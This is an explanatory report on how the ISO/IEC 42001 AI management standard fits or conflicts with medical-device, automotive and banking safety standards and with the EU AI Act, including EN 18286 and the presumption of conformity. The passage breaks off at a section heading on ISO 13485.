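# How cross-sector AI management standards fit or conflict with safety standards for medical software, cars and finance

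## What are these standards, and why can several apply to one product?

A technical standard is a document in which a committee of experts sets out an agreed way of doing something, from cutting a screw thread to managing a risk. When a company puts artificial intelligence into a regulated product, several standards, written by different committees with different aims, often apply to the same software. For example, several could apply to a tool that examines new chest X-rays and moves any that show a possible emergency, such as a collapsed lung, to the front of the radiologist's queue.

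In the European Union, two laws apply to this tool. The Medical Devices Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, applies because software with a medical purpose counts as a device, and the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies because the software is an AI system. Several standards are also relevant. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how the company manages AI. ISO 13485 covers a device maker's quality system, ISO 14971 the management of a device's risks, and IEC 62304 the development and maintenance of its software. EN 18286, added in October 2026, covers the quality system that the AI Act requires. ISO/IEC 42001 is a horizontal standard, meaning it applies to all industries, while ISO 14971 is a sector standard, meaning it applies to a single industry. Following one does not excuse the company from following the other, because ISO/IEC 42001 is about an organisation and ISO 14971 is about a device.

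### Who writes standards, and when they stop being optional

Two non-governmental bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish most of the standards in this field. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts to the technical committees and vote on the results. Europe also has its own standards bodies, with CEN covering general subjects, CENELEC electrical ones and ETSI telecommunications. In June 2021, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. According to the European Commission's FAQ on AI standards, the committee's experts come from industry, academia and civil society and join through their national bodies.

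The same text can be published at several of these levels. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) is the same text under a national number. It sells for about 242 Australian dollars, since standards, unlike laws, usually cost money to read. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), dated 18 March 2026, is the European adoption, and it has corresponding British, Dutch, Irish, Swedish and Spanish editions.

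Nobody has to follow a standard merely because it exists, but a hospital group can make an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate a condition of its tender, and a supplier that wants the contract then has little choice. One standard can also require another through a "normative reference", which Adam Leon Smith's *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* describes as a requirement in one standard that makes a second indispensable to it. A company that relies on the first must then follow the second as well, at least as far as the reference extends. EU law also attaches legal benefits to certain standards, and for some products those benefits are large enough that the standards are voluntary mainly in a formal sense.

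### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which means it covers how an organisation sets AI policy, assigns duties, checks itself and improves. Any organisation that provides or uses AI-based products or services can apply it, including both the maker of the X-ray tool and the hospital that buys it.

The core requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which take up about a dozen pages according to the contents list from ISO/IEC (2023). Clause 4 requires the company to define its circumstances, who has a stake in its AI, and which parts of the business the management system will cover. Clause 5 requires top management to commit to the system, adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Under clause 6, which covers planning, the company sets objectives and decides how to assess and treat AI risks and how to assess the impact of its AI systems. Clause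 7 covers resources, competence, awareness, communication and documents. Under clause 8, the company carries out its plans, so risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment appear there again. Clause 9 covers measurement, internal audit and management review, and clause 10 covers the correction of failures and continual improvement.

Annex A then supplies a catalogue of controls, that is, specific measures a company can take. There are 38, in nine subject areas, and the headings of Annex B, which gives guidance on each control in turn, allow a count:

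| Subject area | Controls |
|---|---|
| Policies on AI | 3 |
| Internal organisation | 2 |
| Resources for AI systems | 5 |
| Assessing impacts | 4 |
| AI system life cycle | 9 |
| Data | 5 |
| Information for interested parties | 4 |
| Use of AI systems | 3 |
| Suppliers, customers and other third parties | 3 |

The life-cycle group comes closest to engineering. It includes controls on specifying requirements, verifying and validating the system, monitoring it in operation and keeping event logs.

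A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls. As Ami Mohandas explains in a blog post on the annex, it must write a statement of applicability, which justifies including or excluding each control. The hospital in the example develops nothing, so it might exclude most of the controls on development and keep those on use and suppliers. Two organisations with the same certificate may therefore use quite different controls, so a buyer judging a certificate should ask for both the statement of applicability and the scope of the management system.

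The AI system impact assessment is the part with the least precedent in older management standards. Risk assessment under clause 6.1.2 starts from the organisation and its objectives. The impact assessment, which clause 6.1.4 introduces and clause 8.4 puts into practice, covers consequences for individuals, groups and society. For the X-ray tool, it would have to include the consequences for a patient whose collapsed lung the software misses, and examine whether the software misses more cases in some groups, such as children or patients scanned in bed with a portable machine.

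A private auditor called a certification body, not ISO, examines the organisation's management system and issues the certificate to the organisation. The certificate does not cover the X-ray tool itself. An unsigned catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, describes a three-year certification cycle with a surveillance audit each year, which is usual for ISO management-system certificates.

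### How a product safety standard differs

A product safety standard requires a device maker to show that a specific product is acceptably safe for a specific use. Risk here means the probability of harm combined with its severity, a definition that ISO 14971 and the AI Act largely share. The engineers first list the ways the tool could hurt someone. It could miss a collapsed lung and leave the image at the back of the queue, or raise so many false alarms that real emergencies wait behind them. They estimate how probable and how severe each harm is, add protective measures (such as a time limit after which a radiologist reads every image regardless of the software's result), and test whether those measures work. They then judge the remaining risk against criteria the company set beforehand.

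ISO 14971 is in one sense a process standard, since it lets the manufacturer set the criteria for acceptable risk and contains no maximum miss rate for collapsed lungs. But its process ends in a judgement about one device, while an ISO/IEC 42001 audit ends in a judgement about an organisation. The auditor looks for evidence that the company has a procedure for assessing risks, follows it, keeps records and acts on what it finds. A company could deserve its certificate and still sell a tool that misses too many emergencies. A safe tool could also come from a small firm with no certificate.

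The contents list of ISO/IEC 42001 gives a rough sense of how its focus differs from that of safety standards. The word "safety" heads only one entry, which is one of eleven possible organisational objectives in Annex C, and that annex is informative, so it contains no requirements. Headings are a crude measure, though, because a competent impact assessment of a medical tool could hardly ignore harm to patients.

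The phrase "in this use" matters as much as "this item". The AI Act calls this use the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If the company sells the X-ray software to sort the queue, a missed collapsed lung causes a delay, because a radiologist will still read the image. If the company sells the software to replace that reading, no one may notice the collapsed lung. The company must therefore update the risk file when the intended purpose changes, even if the code stays the same, and the device's legal class may change too.

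Horizontal and sector standards do not divide neatly into standards for organisations and standards for products. ISO 13485, for example, is a management-system standard for one sector, medical devices. Finance fits this division even less well, because a loan model has no physical hazards and supervisors, rather than standards committees, wrote most of the rules that matter to a bank.

| Sector | Standard or guidance | What it covers |
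|---|---|---|
| All | ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI |
| Medical devices | ISO 13485 | Quality management at device makers |
| Medical devices | ISO 14971 | Risk management for a device throughout its life |
| Medical devices | IEC 62304 | Life-cycle processes for device software |
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems |
| Road vehicles | ISO 21448 | Hazards from functions that fall short without any fault |
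| Road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles |
| Banking | SS1/23, from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority | How a bank develops, validates and controls its models |

### Providers and deployers

The AI Act assigns most of its duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The X-ray company is a provider, and the hospital is a deployer. A hospital that builds such a tool in-house and puts it into service under its own name is both.

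A company can also take over as provider of someone else's system if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Since July 2026 the Act has specified that the original provider must then give the new one enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

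ISO/IEC 42001 has no comparable division of legal liability. It has a control on allocating responsibilities between an organisation and its partners, suppliers and customers, but leaves them to decide who is responsible for what.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested in support of a law and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Many specialists, including Smith, call a standard harmonised as soon as it is requested, but it has legal effect only once it is cited. The Commission first issues a formal request identifying which legal requirements the standard should cover. CEN and CENELEC then write the text, while Commission officials observe the meetings but do not help with the drafting. After the standard is published, the Commission compares it with the law and decides whether to cite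 it. Smith's reason for this check is that the standards bodies could in theory adopt something "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong".

Citation brings the presumption of conformity. If the X-ray company follows a cited standard on record-keeping, for example, authorities must presume that its tool meets the Act's record-keeping requirement unless they can prove otherwise. The presumption covers a requirement only as far as the standard does, according to *Article 40* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the amended text. It also applies only under the law for which the Commission cited the standard, so a presumption under the Medical Devices Regulation does not carry over to the AI Act.

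Instead of taking this shortcut, a company may use any document as evidence of compliance, including ISO/IEC 42001, a sector standard or its own internal specification. It must then show how that document meets each legal requirement. Smith expects this more laborious route to matter most before the standards are cited.

For some products, though, whether a manufacturer has applied nominally voluntary standards can determine which assessment procedure it may use. Certain EU product laws, such as those on toys and radio equipment, let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Where such a product is a high-risk AI system, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute "common specifications", covering all of the AI Act's technical requirements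 for high-risk systems. Otherwise, the manufacturer needs an outside assessor.

Most of the standards do not exist yet. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, on ten subjects:

- risk management
- data governance and quality
- logging
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for their standards and then the extended deadline of August 2025. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, had come out and the rest were still in development.

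ISO/IEC 42001 does not fill the gap, even in its European edition. The Commission considers its goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so it asked for a separate standard. The "EN" in EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 shows only that CEN adopted the text, but it is easily misread, especially because JTC 21 is also writing the AI Act's standards.

Article 40(1) attaches the presumption to the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and to the duties on general-purpose models, but the duty to run a quality management system is in Article 17. A sentence that the 2026 amendments added to Article 40(2) refers to a presumption covering Article 17 as well as the technical requirements, but in connection with future standards meant to serve both the AI Act and a product law. It is therefore not entirely clear how much legal protection a citation of EN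 18286 would give.

### Section A, Section B and the start dates

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can qualify as one. The first is to be a product covered by a law in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, where the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, meaning a check by an outside body before sale. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III. That list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, which is how the Act reaches banks, whose business Annex I does not cover.

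Much of the argument about the first route concerns safety components. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a household gas appliance. AI that tunes combustion to save energy has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. AI that plans heating times around the family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure leaves people cold or with a larger bill. The July 2026 amendments added a similar test to the Act. The X-ray tool does not depend on this test because it is itself a medical device, so it only has to meet the second condition to be high-risk. Software that informs diagnosis normally meets that condition, since device law sends it to a notified body, an independent organisation with authority under EU law to assess products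 before sale. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a commentary on official guidance, most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk under the AI Act, but this does not change their class under device law.

The effect of high-risk status depends on which section of Annex I lists the product's law. The amended list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* has eleven laws in Section A, including those on medical devices, in vitro diagnostics, toys, lifts, radio equipment and pressure equipment. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to these products, alongside the product law. The X-ray company goes through a single conformity assessment under the Medical Devices Regulation, during which the notified body checks the AI Act's technical requirements and the quality management system.

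Section B lists nine laws, covering motor vehicles, aviation, rail, marine equipment and, since the 2026 amendments, machinery. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to these products: the classification rule in Article 6(1), a provision on real-world testing, and a set of final articles, most of which amend the sector laws themselves. The Act's high-risk requirements therefore bind a carmaker with a high-risk driver-assistance system only once EU lawmakers write them into vehicle law, and only in the form used there. Under the amended aviation regulation, for example, the Commission must take those requirements "into account" when it adopts new rules on AI safety components, which is a looser duty than copying them. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reported. The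 July 2026 amendments left them in Section A, though they could still be moved.

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, and the EU cited the late standards as one reason for the delay. The rules will therefore cover a bank's credit-scoring system eight months before they cover the X-ray tool.

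Products already on sale get further relief. If the X-ray company lawfully sells a first unit before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model after that date without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. For other systems, all the high-risk obligations may begin when the company retrains or redesigns the software, since either could count as a significant change.

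## Where do ISO/IEC 42001 and safety standards overlap, and where do they contradict?

The company behind the X-ray tool has to read ISO/IEC 42001 alongside ISO 13485, ISO 14971 and the AI Act. For any two requirements, it needs to know whether the same work satisfies both and, if not, whether it can meet both. The requirements may duplicate each other, complement each other, use the same word with different meanings, or contradict each other.

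Duplication means that one piece of work, with one record, would satisfy both auditors without changes. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company must keep evidence of each nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement) and of what it did in response. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, contains the same rule, with a note that the wording is identical. ISO 13485 requires much the same of device makers, so one log can meet all three requirements.

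Requirements complement each other when each covers something the other leaves open. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the case of TechMed, a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a medical product called MedScan AI. TechMed has already done much of the quality management work that Article 17 of the AI Act requires. But the certificate doesn't determine the product's legal class or replace the notified body, and it would not help a court decide whether the software should have scheduled a particular test. TechMed has to address these matters separately, and nothing in that work conflicts with the certificate.

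A mismatch of meaning occurs when both texts use the same word for different things. Replacing the word with each text's own definition shows whether the requirements still match. For "quality", they don't. In ISO 9000, the vocabulary behind the general quality standard ISO 9001, quality is the degree to which something's characteristics meet requirements, including what customers expect. In CEN-CENELEC's draft, it is a set of characteristics that meets regulatory requirements. The drafters deleted "degree of", and the definition mentions only regulatory requirements. This suggests that a product either has quality or lacks it, and that a hospital's satisfaction with the tool doesn't count. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that this surprises many people who have not worked with regulatory quality systems.

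Two requirements contradict each other only if a company can't meet both, however much it spends. For example, a rule to destroy training images when a product retires would contradict a rule to keep the same images for ten years. The draft of EN 18286 comes close to this, since it requires a mechanism for destroying data no longer in use and also requires companies to keep documents for at least the lifetime of the system. It avoids the contradiction by letting companies archive the data instead and by requiring that destruction not prevent legal compliance.

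### Risk to the company and risk to the patient

ISO 31000, ISO's general guideline on managing risk, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same tradition. The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be good or bad, so the chance of winning a large contract counts as a risk. ISO 14971 and the AI Act instead define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so it covers only harmful outcomes.

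Suppose the X-ray tool misses one in 20 collapsed lungs overall, but one in five on images from portable machines, which make up 3% of scans. Under ISO/IEC 42001 the company chooses its own objectives, and suppose its main ones are to sign up 50 hospitals and keep complaints low. The portable images hardly affect either objective, so a manager could rate the problem as minor. In the ISO 14971 risk file, the same problem would rank near the top because it could kill a patient and the miss rate is four times the average. A careful company would still catch it under ISO/IEC 42001, either through the impact assessment or because it had made patient safety an objective.

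The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, has made the definition of risk one of its main criticisms of international AI standards. Its 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, argues that these standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, while standards for the Act must focus on risks to individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls the two definitions of risk incompatible. They are incompatible if a company wants a single score for each problem, but it can meet both requirements by recording one estimate of the risk to its objectives and another of the risk to individuals. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) takes this approach in a scheme for using several AI frameworks together, which keeps the risk assessment from each framework separate.

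ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on assessing the impact of AI systems on individuals and society. *AI Agents Under EU Law* considers it closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to the Act's concern with rights. However, the JRC brief points out that documents containing only guidance and recommendations never bring a presumption of conformity, so ISO/IEC 42005 can't bring one.

Even ISO 14971 and the AI Act, which share the same formula for risk, differ on what counts as harm. ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment, while CEN-CENELEC's draft adds interference with fundamental rights. If the X-ray tool ranked patients of one ethnic group lower but no one came to physical harm from the wait, the problem would belong in the AI Act's risk file but have no clear place in a traditional device file. When rights are at stake, the draft also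 requires the company to judge severity by considering how many people the problem affects, whether anyone can put it right, and whether those affected are under 18. Many device makers score severity from one to five and would have to decide how to fit these factors in.

The term "high-risk" is also easily misunderstood. As Dhiman explains, the Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by checking whether its intended purpose is on a predefined list, not by measuring the probability and severity of harm. A product can therefore be high-risk in law even if its engineers have good evidence that it rarely hurts anyone.

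The draft of EN 18286 uses "risk" in two senses. Clause 6.1 covers risks to the quality system, such as a shortage of qualified staff, while Clause 8.1 covers risks the AI system poses to people. A note warns readers not to confuse the two.

### Controls that a company may leave out

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may have excluded some of the 38 controls in Annex A, as long as it justified each exclusion. Product law doesn't let companies exclude requirements this way. If the X-ray company excluded the controls on data, its certificate could still be valid, but it would not be evidence that the company meets the part of Article 17 that requires systems and procedures for data management.

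Smith gives this as a reason why a harmonised standard for the Act could not copy the design of ISO/IEC 42001. Such a standard may not leave a provider to make arbitrary decisions, and Smith's example is picking from a list of controls. "Arbitrary" is a little too strong for ISO/IEC 42001, since an auditor can challenge a weak justification. But the auditor judges it against the company's own risk assessment, which may start from the company's objectives.

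The draft of EN 18286 also lets a provider choose how to show that it meets each of the Act's technical requirements. It can use harmonised standards, the Commission's common specifications, other standards or its own technical solution. A maker of AI fall detectors, for instance, could use a method it developed in-house. It must then document which requirements the harmonised standards don't cover, justify its method and supply objective evidence that it meets every one of them. If the company wants its ISO/IEC 42001 work to count towards compliance, it can adopt every control relevant to the Act.

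### Continual improvement and a fixed design

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to continually improve its management system, while a notified body assesses a particular version of a medical device. The two are compatible because the company can improve its management system without changing the device's design. For example, it can train its staff better, speed up a slow complaints procedure or tighten its checks on suppliers for years without retraining the model.

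The requirement to take corrective action creates the pressure to change the product. If monitoring shows that the tool fails on portable images, the company has to react, and the obvious reaction is to retrain the model. It may need approval before it can sell the retrained version. Until then, it can warn hospitals, instruct them to switch the tool off for portable images, or withdraw it. Any of these would act on the problem, so the company can meet both the corrective action and approval requirements, although patients may wait longer for the better version.

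The draft of EN 18286 also contains a procedure for planning changes in advance. Under the AI Act, a change counts as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider that expects to retrain its model can therefore describe the retraining before the first assessment. The draft suggests documenting the data and test methods, the numerical limits a new version must meet, the way to tell versions apart, and the combined effect of several changes. Medical device regulators have similar procedures.

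### Two meanings of "validation"

Machine-learning developers usually split their data into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for comparing settings, and a test set for a final check. The developers of the X-ray tool might use the validation set to choose how confident the software must be before it moves an image to the front of the queue. Because they pick the setting that does best on those images, the score there tends to be too optimistic.

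In engineering, verification means showing that a product meets its specification, while validation means showing that it suits its intended purpose. Suppose the specification requires the X-ray tool to flag 95% of collapsed lungs within a minute. If tests confirm that it does, the company has verified the tool. But if the hospital's system refreshes the radiologist's queue only every half hour, patients benefit much less than the company intended, which a proper validation would reveal.

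CEN-CENELEC's draft uses the engineering meaning of "validation", and a note states that this has no direct connection with the validation sets machine-learning developers use. The draft requires a validation plan with numerical limits or other suitable acceptance criteria. The provider must take the instructions for use into account and finish validation before the product goes on sale. The AI Act uses both meanings. Its definition of "validation data" covers data for tuning a model, while Article 17 requires "validation procedures" before, during and after development. A document titled "Validation results" could therefore contain a tuning score that is almost no help in judging how the product will perform in a hospital. The simplest remedy is to call the developers' dataset a "tuning set" in any file that an auditor will read.

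The names of roles can mislead in the same way. ISO/IEC 42001 distinguishes AI providers from AI producers, among other roles that Dhiman lists. ISO calls a company that designs and develops AI a producer, but under the AI Act the same company is a provider if it sells the system under its own name. Copying a table of responsibilities from the ISO file into the legal file could therefore assign the Act's duties to the wrong firm.

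### Are true contradictions rare?

True contradictions between ISO/IEC 42001 and safety standards seem rare, mainly because ISO/IEC 42001 sets so few requirements for the product itself. A contradiction needs two specific requirements for the same thing, and most of ISO/IEC 42001 only requires companies to have processes. A requirement to have a testing procedure, for example, hardly ever rules out a particular test. None of the mismatches above is a contradiction, because a company can keep two risk estimates, adopt the controls that the law makes necessary, improve its procedures around a fixed design, and carry out both kinds of validation.

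However, a company can create a contradiction through its own AI policy. Suppose the X-ray company promises to release a retrained model within 30 days of finding a bias, but the notified body needs three months to approve the change. The company can't keep its promise without breaking device law. It can fix this by rewriting the policy, for example to promise a warning or a withdrawal within 30 days and a retrained model as soon as the law allows.

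More prescriptive standards would make conflicts harder to avoid. The JRC brief calls for clear and explicit requirements that an assessor can verify, which make a standard useful for enforcing a law. But if a cross-sector standard required that a person always be able to cancel an AI system's action, and a vehicle safety requirement was that nothing may interrupt emergency braking once it has begun, no carmaker could meet both. According to Smith, the Commission's request to the standards bodies therefore calls for consistency with standards for products already under EU law. Smith lists avoiding conflicting requirements among the difficulties of drafting EN 18286.

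The draft of EN 18286 leaves the provider to deal with any remaining conflict. The provider must write down the requirements for each AI system, including all applicable legal requirements, and make sure they do not conflict with each other. The draft gives no method for resolving a conflict between two laws.

The belief that contradictions are rare is based on reasoning about how ISO/IEC 42001 works, not on a count of contradictions. People who publish mappings between these documents look for matching requirements, so their results can't show how often requirements conflict.

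### Why Europe wrote EN 18286

The main problem with using ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act has been that it covers too little. Standards bodies at first expected it to play a large part. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) reported in January 2024 that they were giving it the highest priority in their response to the Commission. But *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023), written for the JRC, had already compared the standards then under consideration with the legal text. It found that the international standards covered the Act's requirements only in part, though European committees already planned to fill many of the gaps.

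According to Smith, the AI Office, the Commission department responsible for the Act, let it be known in May 2024 that the final law and ISO/IEC 42001 matched only in part. That autumn, JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, decided to write its own standard on quality management. It also declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) attributes this to the special features of the European context.

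The JRC brief describes ISO/IEC 42001 as "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act", though it states that its views are not necessarily the Commission's official position. It also acknowledges that some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 are relevant and suggests that a new standard could refer to them. CEN-CENELEC's draft reuses some of the ISO/IEC 42001 text, with notes identifying modified versions of the passages on top management, policy, objectives and the reporting of concerns.

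The draft of EN 18286 went out for comments and votes from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes EN 18286 as not specific to any sector, but about half of it resembles a sector standard. In *EN 18286*, a webinar for the British standards body BSI, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) divide the standard into two layers. Clauses 4 to 7 and 10 deal with the organisation and are closest to ISO/IEC 42001. Clauses 8 and 9 cover each AI system from design to use and are closest to ISO 13485. An audit against EN 18286 therefore checks whether the quality system keeps each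 AI system in a defined set in line with the Act.

### Article 17, item by item

Article 17(1) of the AI Act lists thirteen things a provider's quality management system must include. The table below compares them with the clauses in CEN-CENELEC's draft and the nearest parts of ISO/IEC 42001. The right-hand column mostly follows Naderi and colleagues, but the risk management entry reflects the difference in definitions.

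| Article 17(1) | Draft EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Strategy for complying with the law, including conformity assessment | 4.4, 9.3 | No equivalent |
| (b) Design and its verification | 8.3 | General process requirements; optional controls |
| (c) Development and quality control | 8.4 | General process requirements; optional controls |
| (d) Testing and validation | 8.4 | General process requirements; optional controls |
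| (e) Technical standards to apply | 4.4 | No equivalent |
| (f) Data management | 8.5 | Optional controls |
| (g) Risk management | 8.1 | Risk and impact assessment, with a different definition of risk |
| (h) Monitoring after sale | 9.4 | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| (i) Reporting serious incidents | 9.5 | No equivalent |
| (j) Communication with authorities and others | 7.3 | No equivalent |
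| (k) Documents and records | 4.5, 8.7 | Close match for general documents |
| (l) Resources, including security of supply | 7.1, 9.2 | Close match for general resources |
| (m) Who is accountable | 5.3 | Close match |

By this count, three of the thirteen items have a close match in ISO/IEC 42001, six have a partial match and four have none. The close matches are all about running an organisation. The JTC 21 committee's December 2025 newsletter, cited in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, also confirms that ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover all the Act's quality management requirements.

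The BSI comparison is somewhat harsh on ISO/IEC 42001, which has optional controls for monitoring a system in operation and communicating incidents. BSI also has a commercial interest because it sells training and certification. One of its slides states that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment, but Smith notes that the Act lets the providers of most such systems assess themselves.

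The standards still differ on incidents. Suppose a patient dies after the tool leaves an X-ray of a collapsed lung at the back of the queue. Under the draft of EN 18286, the company must investigate whether the tool contributed, and report the death to the authorities within ten days if a link is at least reasonably plausible. The limit is two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure and 15 days for other serious incidents. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might look for a plan for communicating about incidents, but the standard sets no reporting deadlines.

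### What the presumption of conformity covers

A harmonised standard may have an Annex ZA, a table that matches its clauses to the law. In CEN-CENELEC's draft, the table covers all thirteen items of Article 17(1), the first sentence of Article 11(1) (technical documentation) and Article 72 (monitoring after sale). It marks Article 17(2) "Not covered" and omits Articles 17(3) and 17(4). The final text numbers some clauses differently, so a company should check the table in the published edition and any restriction in the Commission's decision.

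The two missing paragraphs matter little because neither adds a task for which a company would need a presumption of conformity. Article 17(3) lets a company combine quality systems, and Article 17(4) gives banks a partly separate route to compliance.

The omission of Article 17(2) matters more to small companies. That paragraph makes the quality system proportionate to the provider's size, as long as the provider keeps the rigour and protection that the Act requires. A firm of six people might decide that one person can approve both the design and the tests. If an authority objects, the firm can't rely on a presumption that it simplified its system by the right amount.

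For the risk management entry, the presumption applies only if the company also uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9 of the Act. The draft cites another standard, prEN 18228, as one way to build such a system, but that standard is still in development. For now, a company has to show compliance with Article 9 by other means.

The citation does not remove the doubt about Article 40(1), which attaches the presumption to the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The draft's definitions place the Act's "essential requirements" in the section of the law that contains those articles, yet its Annex ZA lists Article 17 under that heading. Only the sentence from Article 11 clearly fits Article 40(1). The Commission's decision to cite the standard suggests that it accepts the wider reading, which includes Article 17. A national authority would find that hard to ignore, but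 a court could still have to decide.

### Adding EN 18286 to an existing quality system

A device maker that already follows ISO 13485 does not need a second quality system. Article 17(3) of the AI Act lets a provider with quality management duties under a sector's EU law build the Act's quality management requirements into its existing system. The introduction to CEN-CENELEC's draft also says that no separate system is required. It gives ISO 13485 as an example and calls it desirable to build the new requirements into existing processes.

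For the X-ray company, this would mean extending its existing procedures. It would add steps on collecting and labelling data to its design procedure, fundamental rights to its risk procedure, and a check for incidents it must report under the AI Act to its complaints procedure. It would also need a written strategy for complying with the Act. Auditors could then examine one set of procedures, but the company would still have to show which ones meet each clause of EN 18286, because ISO 13485 alone gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

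*The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an article by the law firm CMS, concludes that most organisations can adapt what they have rather than rebuild it. It points to two annexes that map the draft to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. The draft has no such annex for ISO 13485, so medical device makers have to match the clauses themselves. But they may have less to add than a company with only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because they already control designs and monitor products after sale.

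### What the published mappings show

The annex that matches the draft of EN 18286 with ISO/IEC 42001 mostly pairs clause headings, such as "Planning" with "Planning" and "Support" with "Support". It lists no counterpart for the draft's strategy for legal compliance or for any of its clause 9, which covers monitoring and incidents. The table for ISO 9001 is almost identical, although that standard is not about AI, because ISO gives its management-system standards a common structure. A match between headings therefore shows only that both documents have a section on the same subject.

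Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap between EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 as "High" in six areas, including documents and performance evaluation. They call this their own assessment and do not explain how they scored it. They also checked clause by clause whether a provider with no high-risk systems could use EN 18286. They judged about 47% of it fully assessable for such a provider, 37% usable with some reinterpretation, and the remaining 16% to have no purpose because it covers legal duties the provider does not have.

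Other mappings compare ISO/IEC 42001 with the AI Act directly. Dhiman read the official texts and earlier comparisons, coded their concepts and sorted them into eight areas of governance, but did no field test. He also describes an earlier mapping, UGAF-ITS, which reduces ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and a voluntary US framework to twelve shared controls for intelligent transport systems. He criticises such tables because they can make the documents look interchangeable, even though one is a law about AI systems and another is a voluntary standard about organisations.

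The Art of Service's *EU AI Act ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), a commercial product, gives a larger count. Its reviewers examined 79 possible matches and rejected none. The company says this is because there were few candidates and every match held up, but a lenient review would have produced the same result. The Art of Service also warns that its figure only estimates how much of ISO/IEC 42001 a company can meet with its AI Act evidence. A company that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate needs to know how much of the AI Act it can meet with its ISO/IEC 42001 evidence.

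## What must a maker of AI medical software satisfy?

A medical device maker usually comes to ISO/IEC 42001 last. Before the X-ray company can sell its tool, it needs a quality system, a risk file and a controlled software process, for which most makers use ISO 13485, ISO 14971 and IEC 62304. Two documents from 2026 add detail on machine learning and on training data. EU device law doesn't name any of these standards, but the Commission has cited the European editions of ISO 13485 and ISO 14971 under the Medical Devices Regulation, so a maker that follows them is presumed to conform with the parts of that law they cover. IEC 62304 has no such citation, although the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, regards it as the state of the art.

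### ISO 13485 and the quality system

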